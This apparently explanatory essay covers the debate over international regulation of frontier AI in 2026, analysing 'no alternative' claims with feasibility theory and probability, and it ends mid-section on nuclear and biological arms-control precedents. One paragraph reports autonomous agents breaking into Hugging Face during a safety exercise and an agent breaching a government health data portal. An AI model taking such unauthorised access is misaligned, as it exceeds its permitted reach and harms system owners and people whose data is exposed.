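# Is there a real alternative to international regulation of advanced AI? How to judge "no alternative" claims

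## The dispute over international rules for advanced AI

International regulation of AI means rules on the development or use of AI systems that bind several states. These could range from a ban by a few governments on a single military use to a treaty that caps how powerful new systems can become and sends inspectors to check. The idea of a global regulator drew wide attention in spring 2023, when three cofounders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed an international agency for "superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working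 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

No such agency exists. Some people now hold that binding limits on advanced AI cannot work, so countries can only race or adapt. Others hold that only binding limits can prevent a catastrophe. Both are no-alternative claims, which assert that every option but one for reaching a goal is impossible or will fail. If a government believes limits are impossible, it has no reason to send negotiators and may never find out that it was wrong, while one that believes only a full treaty will work may pass over modest measures it could have had.

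### How developers build frontier AI, and where states could step in

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building its successors. Developers train it on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, connected in data centres. In a training run, which can last weeks or months, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

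Suppose, for illustration, that a training run needs $10^{26}$ FLOP and each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The run then takes $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ chip-seconds, which is about 29 days for a company with 100,000 chips and almost eight years for a group with 1,000. Only a handful of countries make advanced chips, so the chips are a chokepoint, a scarce input that the technology depends on and through which governments can control it.

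A training run produces a file of weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. People who think limits are hopeless tend to point to this ease of copying, while those who think limits could work tend to emphasize the chips needed for training.

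People use the phrase "international regulation" loosely for several kinds of arrangement between governments. The lightest is an incident hotline, which one government uses to warn another that an AI system has gone wrong. A hotline doesn't restrict anyone's development, so strictly it is diplomacy rather than regulation. Governments could also share methods for testing models before release, or ban particular uses, such as letting software decide on a nuclear launch. The most ambitious proposals limit development itself, for instance by prohibiting any training run above a certain number of FLOP, and add verification so that each party can check that the others comply. An objection to a limit on development may not apply to a hotline, and a dispute can go on for a long time when one person means a worldwide cap and the other means a hotline.

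### Who holds which position

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes close to claiming that global limits cannot work. The US–China summit in September 2026 produced thin results, and the US broadcaster VOA paraphrased McGuire as saying they may be near the limit of what "the current bilateral relationship can accommodate". He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this contest complicates any talks on cooperation. His claim is limited to the current relationship between the two countries, and he still thinks dialogue is useful for building confidence. Opponents of a slowdown often argue more bluntly that if the United States does not build superintelligence, China will.

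President Donald Trump's position sounds similar but is a refusal. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and "won't allow that to happen", Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His refusal matters a great deal to whether governments will try for global limits soon, but much less to whether those limits would work.

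On the other side, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, called in November for developers and governments to "stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China". The progressive news site Common Dreams quoted him in its coverage of an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang had warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI and had asked the industry to leave its "default path". Fithian agreed with the essay's main argument but objected to its remedy, because Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, wants a temporary global pause because he thinks society is unprepared for AI-enabled cyberattacks, bioterrorism or loss of control. He called giving up on international policy prematurely "a loser attitude" and said that China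 is also worried.

Even Fithian, who called a halt and a deal with China "the obvious alternative", does not quite say that nothing less would work. That claim would also require showing that every weaker measure fails. Supporters of a ban have drafted an international agreement on superintelligence, while members of Congress such as Yassamin Ansari and Bernie Sanders are asking for American rules first. Others reject the premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", and she sees the danger in the people who control the technology. Someone who agrees with her has little reason to support a cap on training runs, but might well want strict rules on surveillance or automated warfare.

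A third group wants narrow agreements where states can reach them and national measures for the rest. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* sets out this view in detail. A "regime complex" is a patchwork of overlapping institutions with different members and nobody in overall charge, like the one that already exists for climate change. For AI, the patchwork would have to build shared scientific understanding, set standards, spread the benefits and protect collective security. The paper argues that negotiating and ratifying treaties "will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term". This middle position therefore also includes an impossibility claim, though one limited in time and subject. The paper recommends starting with non-binding declarations and norms, some of which may later harden into law.

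The paper acknowledges that a patchwork of arrangements leaves gaps, duplicates work, and lets dissatisfied states choose whichever forum suits them. It cites cyberspace as a cautionary example. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has similarly modest expectations for US–China talks. He told VOA that the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. A supporter of a global cap would reply that states can conclude any number of such arrangements without changing frontier development. Everything the two leading AI powers agreed in 2026 is consistent with that reply.

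### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May, after which China's foreign ministry confirmed a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). When Xi Jinping came to Washington in late September, the two governments named it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and scheduled it to meet by November on "risks and benefits". The name follows the Trump administration, which now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, a much wider use of the term than the one above. The governments also agreed to open a channel for incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described the same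 summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

Earlier in the year, nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents were powered by OpenAI models. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access of this kind would be a likely trigger for a warning over the hotline. He said each government first needs a domestic system that obliges large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, officials may have nothing to pass on. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, probably with technical staff assigned to the job.

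In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and lead American official on relations with China, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, but warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

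Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would be a real restriction on use if both governments honoured it, but the evidence for it is thin. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, as the Czech site Volný reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Volný also pointed out that Bessent had not said whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or someone must confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who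 would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, set a narrower precedent by agreeing that humans must retain the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend the principle to major military operations.

Trump rejected "globalist regulation" before the Shenzhen summit, but said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quoted Bessent as saying of the wider race, "We must stay ahead." Taken together, these remarks most likely mean that "moderate" regulations exclude any that would hold American developers back. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce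 Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Beijing speaks more favorably of international rules than Washington does. Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control", with more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. In late November, China and the Netherlands jointly backed international rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* in the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad. But a government that is trying to catch up gives up little by supporting rules in general. Washington has explicitly refused to slow frontier development, and Beijing has in effect refused too, since it made no commitment to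 slow down at either summit.

### The United Nations, and what is in force

The UN has created two bodies for AI, but neither is a regulator. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments. On 1 July 2026 it released a preliminary report with findings on the trajectory of the science, security, the economy and human rights. The panel said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for states. Its first session was scheduled for Geneva the week after the report's release.

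Guterres wants more than this. In Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He also repeated to the Security Council his call for urgent talks on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Cần lập rào chắn an toàn cho AI*. In both cases he was asking states to begin work on rules. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on 18 November that it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah. Trump gave his refusal in Shenzhen the next day.

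As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development is in force. The White House Accord is voluntary and domestic. iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that US officials met AI companies about the accord in early December, and that its oversight committee is to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

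The European Union's AI Act comes closest to being an exception, because its rules are legally binding and apply across all member states. It bans certain uses, such as social scoring, and imposes testing and transparency requirements that also cover general-purpose models. It does not limit how capable a model a company may train.

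## Putting a "no alternative" claim into a form that can be tested

The absence of a binding limit on frontier AI in late 2026 does not show that such a limit is impossible. To argue that it is, someone has to say who would need to act, what they want to achieve, how long they have, and which options they have examined and rejected. Slogans usually leave out all four. That makes them hard to refute, because a defender can change the goal or the deadline whenever a promising option turns up. In full, a no-alternative claim looks like this:

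> For actor A, with goal G, by time T, every option other than X is impossible or fails.

Changing any of the four can change the answer. If the goal is to make an AI catastrophe impossible, every option fails, including a treaty, since some state might cheat. If the goal is to halve the chance of one, several options might succeed, alone or together. The actor matters because the United States can cap training runs in Texas and Canada cannot. Timing matters too, because an inspection system that takes five years to build would not help against a danger two years away.

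The list of rejected options can easily be too short. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It also proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Someone who read only the argument against arms control might wrongly conclude that the collection treats regulation as hopeless.

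### "If we don't build it, China will"

On its face this slogan is a forecast about China, though people use it as an argument for building. "We" could be the United States or a single company, and "it" could be anything from a better chatbot to superintelligence. Some of its users have filled in parts of the form. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supplied a goal when he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", a line quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI supplied a date in a 2025 submission to the US government, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Put together, the claim becomes:

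> If the United States aims to keep China from dominating the world through superintelligence, every option up to 2030 other than building superintelligence first, as fast as possible, is impossible or fails.

This version depends on at least five premises:

1. China is trying to build superintelligence and could do it by 2030.
2. China would carry on whatever the United States did, even if Washington offered to stop too and let inspectors check.
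3. Nothing else, such as restricting chips, would hold China back for long enough.
4. The United States would win the race, and its lead would last long enough to matter.
5. Americans could control what they had built.

Someone can be right about the first premise and still be wrong overall. For international regulation, the second premise matters most. "If we don't build it" describes the United States stopping alone, whereas supporters of a treaty want both countries to stop. The slogan may be a good objection to a unilateral pause, but it doesn't address a joint one. People worried about loss of control reject the fifth premise. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less which country builds it first.

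Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the source of the OpenAI quotation, tests a similar argument, that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects three assumptions he finds in it: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down badly, and that racing without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure dates from early 2025, and a gap between existing models is weak evidence about who would reach superintelligence first. The fast copying that shrinks an American lead would also make an international limit less effective. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and deny that there is a race at all, or one worth running.

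The opposite claim needs the same treatment:

> For the world's governments trying to prevent an AI catastrophe before anyone builds superintelligence, every option other than a binding treaty is either impossible or fails.

The claim that there is no alternative to a treaty on superintelligence leaves three premises unstated. The first is that superintelligence is coming and would probably be catastrophic without a treaty. The second is that national laws, safety research and defensive measures would not be enough, even in combination. The third is that a treaty would arrive in time and hold. Campaigners usually argue for the first premise at length, but the claim depends just as much on the other two.

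### What people mean by "impossible"

"Impossible" can mean that nobody could do the thing, that nobody will do it, or that nobody has done it yet. Each meaning requires different evidence, and people often switch between them. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people use "political feasibility" much less precisely than economic or technical feasibility.

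Showing that nobody could do something requires identifying a barrier that no choice can remove. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), call this a hard constraint. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of a theory that requires every citizen to have more than the average national income, which no government could deliver because it is a contradiction. The laws of nature are also hard constraints, and the absolute limit of a builder's budget is one temporarily. No known law of logic or nature stops two governments from capping training runs.

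Most talk of political impossibility concerns things that people will not do. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use the term soft constraints for economic, institutional and cultural conditions that make success less likely without ruling it out. Lawford-Smith includes other people's motives but excludes the agent's own, because otherwise people could escape an obligation just by being unwilling to meet it. Her example is North Korean emigration. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let people leave, since he would only have to lift his own restrictions, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on Kim.

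The same applies to Trump's statement that he "won't allow" global regulation of AI. Trump could bring about American support for such rules by changing his mind, but Mark Carney would have to persuade him, which is much less feasible. Carney could therefore fairly say that global limits aren't feasible, while the same claim from Trump could be an excuse.

Something that nobody has done yet may still become possible. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) gives the example of space flight, which the laws of physics always allowed but which was infeasible in the early twentieth century given what people knew. An AI treaty might likewise need monitoring equipment that engineers have not yet built, in which case the claim that it is impossible needs a date. The lack of a precedent is even weaker evidence of impossibility. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that states never restrain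 a dangerous technology, though it is little evidence of how often they succeed.

### Feasible and likely

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests. One gives a yes or a no: an action is feasible for someone only if no hard constraint rules it out. The other is a matter of degree, and compares how probable outcomes are, given the soft constraints, if the agent tries. Lawford-Smith writes the feasibility of an outcome $O$ as a conditional probability,

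$$\text{feasibility}(O) = P(O \mid \text{best action}),$$

where the best action is whichever of the agent's options gives $O$ the best chance. She prefers this version because very few political proposals are strictly impossible, so a yes-or-no test lets almost everything through.

Whether the outcome will happen also depends on whether anyone makes the attempt. If it cannot come about by accident, then

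$$P(O) = P(\text{try}) \times P(O \mid \text{try}).$$

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments will try one treaty, and a 60 percent chance that it will work if they do. For another treaty, the chance that they will try it is 60 percent, and the chance that it will then work is 10 percent. Each has a 6 percent chance of being tried and working, and a commentator might call both impossible. But the first mainly needs political support, while the second needs a better design.

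It is less obvious who has to try. Lawford-Smith counts a group as one agent only if it has a way of making decisions together, as a fruit-pickers' union does. Without that condition, ending world poverty would count as feasible merely because every country could do its part. The United States and China have no way of making decisions together, so it helps to ask separately how likely a treaty is to work if both governments seriously try, and how likely one government is to bring it about if the other responds as it probably would. The first probability could be high while the second is close to zero.

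The philosopher David Wiens objects, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, that assuming an attempt leaves out whatever prevents people from making one. A president who privately wants a treaty may never propose it because his party would desert him, and a high feasibility figure wouldn't reflect that. This is a good reason to give both numbers but not to merge them, because readers then couldn't tell a refusal to try from a failed attempt.

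Wiens also doubts the distinction between hard and soft constraints, since money, time and political will all run out eventually. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, answers that the distinction depends on the resources of the particular agent. A small group of American volunteers may have to choose between campaigning for electoral reform and campaigning for better health care, whereas a senator can vote for the health bill. Wiens makes a stronger point when he says that some goals are achievable one at a time but not together, and Hamlin says the same about actions. For example, a government might be able to cut off a rival's supply of chips or win the rival's consent to inspections, but not both.

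### How much does ruling out five options prove?

Suppose an analyst looks at five alternatives to racing and concludes that each is 80 percent likely to fail. It is tempting to say that nothing else will work. But if the five succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that they all fail is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

so there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one would work.

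Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the chance that all five options fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if a single cause makes the options all fail or all succeed together, and 0 if at least one option always works, for instance if there are five equally likely futures and a different option works in each. Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that relations between Washington and Beijing are so bad that no option can work, and that otherwise each option independently fails 60 percent of the time. Each option is still 80 percent likely to fail overall, but the chance that all five fail is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6^5$, or about 0.54.

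A list of options is harder to dismiss all at once if they don't all depend on the same condition. A treaty, a shared cap on training runs and joint inspections all need the consent of both the United States and China, so a single refusal would rule out all three. Licensing rules for American developers would still be possible because they don't need China's consent.

To be 90 percent sure that five independent options will all fail, an analyst has to be about 98 percent sure that each one will. That is also enough if nothing is known about how the failures are linked, because the chance that at least one option works can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is five times 2 percent, or 10 percent. Few people can honestly claim to be 98 percent sure about a policy that no government has tried. Even those who can have only assessed the options on their list one at a time.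 Two measures that would fail separately might work together, and someone may think of an option that isn't on the list.

### Making any policy look hopeless

The reverse mistake is to break a policy into many steps, guess a probability for each, and multiply. An AI treaty might need both governments to decide to try, open talks, agree on a text, ratify it, catch violations, and get other countries to comply. If each step has a 60 percent chance, which sounds generous, the treaty's chance of success is $0.6^6$, or just under 5 percent.

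But each figure should be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Governments that have decided to try will probably open talks, and governments that have negotiated a text usually did so because they thought they could ratify it. If the six figures are instead 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 24 percent. The first step concerns whether anyone tries, so the treaty's feasibility is the product of the other five, about 41 percent. Governments may also have a fallback. If a narrower deal has a 15 percent chance of working when the first plan collapses, the overall chance of success rises from 24 percent to about 36 percent.

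None of these figures rests on evidence, so they shouldn't persuade anyone that a treaty has a one-in-three chance. They show how much the answer can change when the guesses change slightly. The same calculation can be applied to racing, which requires the United States to stay ahead, prevent theft of its models, keep control of what it builds, avoid provoking an attack, turn its lead into lasting security and use that power well. If each of these six steps has a 60 percent chance, racing also has about a 5 percent chance of success.

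Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every step is necessary and each probability takes account of the steps before it. But the two errors reinforce each other. Someone can multiply guessed probabilities until each of five alternatives looks 95 percent likely to fail, treat those failures as independent, and conclude with 77 percent confidence that only the policy they favor remains.

### Thatcher, TINA and the rhetoric of reaction

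"There is no alternative", often shortened to TINA, is most closely associated with Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister from 1979 to 1990, who used it to defend her free-market economic program. Séville (2016), in *From 'one right way' to 'one ruinous way'?*, traces this style of argument from Thatcher through Tony Blair's "Third Way" politics to the handling of the euro crisis. The title describes a change in the rhetoric. Thatcher presented her program as the right path, whereas later leaders often defended a policy by warning that ruin would follow without it. In 2010, for example, Angela Merkel warned that if the euro failed, Europe would fail, which was very little evidence for the merits of the rescue she was proposing.

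Séville argues that appeals to necessity help governments push through unpalatable policies and hinder democratic debate. That is a reason to examine such appeals closely, but they can be true even when politicians make them for selfish reasons.

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted arguments against reform into three kinds. A futility argument is that a reform will change nothing, a perversity argument is that it will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, and a jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something valuable that people already have. All three are common in debates about AI. Critics say that developers will evade a cap (futility), that a cap will put the least scrupulous country in the lead (perversity), or that it will cost too much (jeopardy). Trump's objection to rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" is a jeopardy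 argument, because it is about what the rules would cost and allows that they could work.

Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments are hard to combine, because a reform that changes nothing cannot make things worse. A critic of an AI treaty can reconcile them by saying that honest states would obey and dishonest ones would cheat. But then the treaty would have effects, and the argument would depend on how many states would cheat and whether the others would notice.

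He also found similar habits among reformers, who like to say that disaster will follow unless people act at once, or that history is on their side and resistance is pointless. "Only a treaty can save us" fits the first pattern, and "Superintelligence is inevitable" fits the second, although the people who say it often oppose regulation. A claim that fits either pattern may still be true, since some reforms do backfire and some disasters do follow from inaction. But recognizing the pattern helps identify what kind of evidence the speaker should provide.

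### Claims that make themselves true

A government that wrongly decides cooperation isn't worth trying may never discover its mistake, even if it isn't certain that cooperation would fail. Suppose an agreement would work 40 percent of the time if both governments tried, and that each would gain 100 from success but give up 10 to try. Trying is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. A government that puts the chance at 5 percent won't negotiate, so it gets no evidence that its estimate is too low. One that puts it at 15 percent will negotiate and may learn that the chance is higher than it thought.

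Talk of a race can also change what the rival does. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one, and warn that the description alone can encourage developers to cut corners. They acknowledge that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals.

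Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how the loop might work. American AI companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain a permanent advantage. Officials in Beijing hear this too, and if they believe it, their sensible response is to catch up at any cost or to stop the leader, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. American officials then point to China's efforts as proof that there was a race all along. Werner calls the result "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a group of British experts make a similar argument in a University of Cambridge essay collection. They think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

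The mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of the competition it explains. Werner's own account includes other causes. Washington restricted exports of chip technology, which would give China a reason to build its own industry whatever American executives said. She also notes that the $47.5 billion semiconductor fund China announced in May 2024 was the state's third such round in a decade. By her account, the AI companies had changed their message only in the previous two years, so China's push for its own chips began well before the change. Race rhetoric probably made an existing rivalry worse, but changing the rhetoric would be unlikely to end it.

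### When the claim is correct

Sometimes there really is no alternative. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard whose only nearby worker cannot pick all the grapes before they spoil, however hard she tries. If no other help can arrive in time, the harvest is lost. Open-weight models are a real example. Nobody can recall them once they are published, so a developer who wants to keep a model out of dangerous hands for good has no alternative to withholding its weights.

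This last claim is convincing because one barrier blocks every form of recall, including those nobody has thought of. The copies are cheap, easy to hide and scattered across the world, and they would remain so even if every government wanted them back. The claim can therefore be judged without estimating the odds of each option in turn.

A claim that international limits are impossible would need to identify a barrier that blocks a narrow ban as well as a full treaty, and that would remain even if Washington and Beijing both wanted limits. If states could hide any training run from any inspector, for example, that would be a serious barrier to a cap on training, but it would not rule out an agreement to test models before release. Trump's refusal is a much weaker barrier, since he or his successor could reverse it.

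Someone who says that only a treaty will work has an equally hard task. They need to explain why all the weaker measures would fail even in combination, and their explanation can't also imply that a treaty would fail. "Companies will always find a way around the rules" doesn't meet this standard, because companies could find a way around a treaty too.

If no single barrier blocks all the alternatives, each one has to be examined separately and ruled out with roughly 98 percent confidence. Ruling them all out would still not show that the remaining option works. If racing has a 10 percent chance of ending well, it still has a 10 percent chance after every alternative has failed. A treaty with only a 5 percent chance of success may still be worth attempting. Lawford-Smith points out that an outcome can be good enough to justify pursuing it even when it is very unlikely, and that only an outcome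 with no chance at all is never worth the effort.

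## Counterexamples: dangerous technologies that were restrained

A common reply to calls for a pause on frontier AI is that no pause could last. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes the argument that even if a pause is feasible in principle, the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to keep to one. People who favor limits usually answer with historical examples. Rival governments have capped their missile defenses, destroyed their nerve gas and phased out profitable chemicals. If powerful states have restrained technologies they wanted, anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain why.

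Advocates disagree about how far this argument goes, and the historical record supports the more cautious view much better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, claims in its *Summary* (2026) of a draft agreement on the subject that "the international community knows how to solve this kind of problem" and points to the nuclear nonproliferation agreements. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker cites similar precedents but says only that states have done things like this before "to some extent", and warns the audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or that anyone fully knows how to make it work.

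### What one case can prove

Even one success disproves the claim that restraint never works, but restraint could still be rare. If it worked once in every fifty attempts, someone who always predicted failure would be right 98 percent of the time. The cases below can't be used to estimate a success rate, because most of them were chosen to make a point.

A case refutes the claim that states never restrain dangerous technologies only if a state wanted the technology, could have obtained it, and chose to hold back. Switzerland's lack of aircraft carriers doesn't count, because the country has no coast. A case is more informative about AI if the state was bound by an agreement with a rival, and more so if the rival could check compliance.

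### The nuclear forecasts that failed

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, later defence secretary, made a no-alternative claim about the atomic bomb. He wrote that every country physically able to build atomic weapons had so far given in to the temptation. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) quotes him in a review of six decades of nuclear forecasts, most of which were too pessimistic. Healey's claim was probably false when he made it. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and Canada had not built one.

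In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy warned the public that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Beaton became more pessimistic after China's first test, and in 1966 he suggested there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Of McNamara's eight, only China and (as far as outsiders can tell) Israel built a weapon within the decade. India and South Africa did so later, and South Africa then dismantled its arsenal.

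Yusuf's main explanation is that early forecasters paid too much attention to which countries could build a bomb and too little to which ones intended to. A 1960 study by the National Planning Association, for example, used measures of technological and industrial strength to conclude that 12 countries could make plutonium weapons within five years. McNamara did consider motives, and rated them low or unclear for most of the countries he looked at. Kennedy left the distinction between ability and intent out of his public warning. The claim "If we don't build it, China will" can go wrong in the same way if the only evidence for it is that China has capable laboratories.

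Although forecasters overestimated how many countries would build the bomb, they also underestimated how quickly a determined one could. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1963 the CIA expected China to have highly enriched uranium ready in 1966 at the earliest, but China exploded a uranium device in 1964. This second error should temper any comfort taken from the first, because a state that breaks an AI agreement would also be determined.

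Gloomy forecasts about nuclear proliferation affected what officials thought they could do. In 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test, CIA analysts saw little realistic hope of doing more than trying to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared a view of history in which nuclear weapons keep spreading. He thinks that because of this view, they kept adjusting the speed and intensity of old policies instead of looking for new ones.

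*Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that most countries saw the bomb as a waste of money and scientific talent. If so, the gap between forecast and outcome represents less restraint than it first appears to, because a country that never wanted the bomb didn't restrain itself by not building one. But Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked toward a weapon and stopped, and South Africa gave up six finished ones. These cases refute Healey's claim whatever the other countries wanted.

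### What nuclear states agreed

The first attempt at international nuclear control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have run or inspected all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out that governments still reached test-ban and nonproliferation agreements later. An observer in 1947 had good evidence that the Baruch Plan had failed, but very little about what governments would sign twenty years later.

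The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other parties promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and received access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which campaigners published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

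Inspectors concentrated on sites that governments declared and missed a secret Iraqi weapons program, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The five recognized nuclear states still have their arsenals, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the world total at about 12,300 warheads. François Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be?*, writes that past proliferation did more harm than people assume when they consider only that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

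The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better precedent for restraining the leaders in a technology than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons. Both superpowers were building interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, and in the late 1960s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy as many as 7,000 launchers. The treaty allowed each country two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The Soviets kept a system of about 100 launchers around Moscow. Each side could check the other by satellite because a nationwide system would have been too large to hide. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

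This case refutes the claim that rivals competing for supremacy never limit an important military technology. It doesn't show that they would do so when compliance is hard to check, or when one of them thinks it is about to win.

### Germ weapons and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban can fail when no one checks compliance. Several powers had developed biological weapons by the 1960s, and President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969. The convention opened for signature in 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate.

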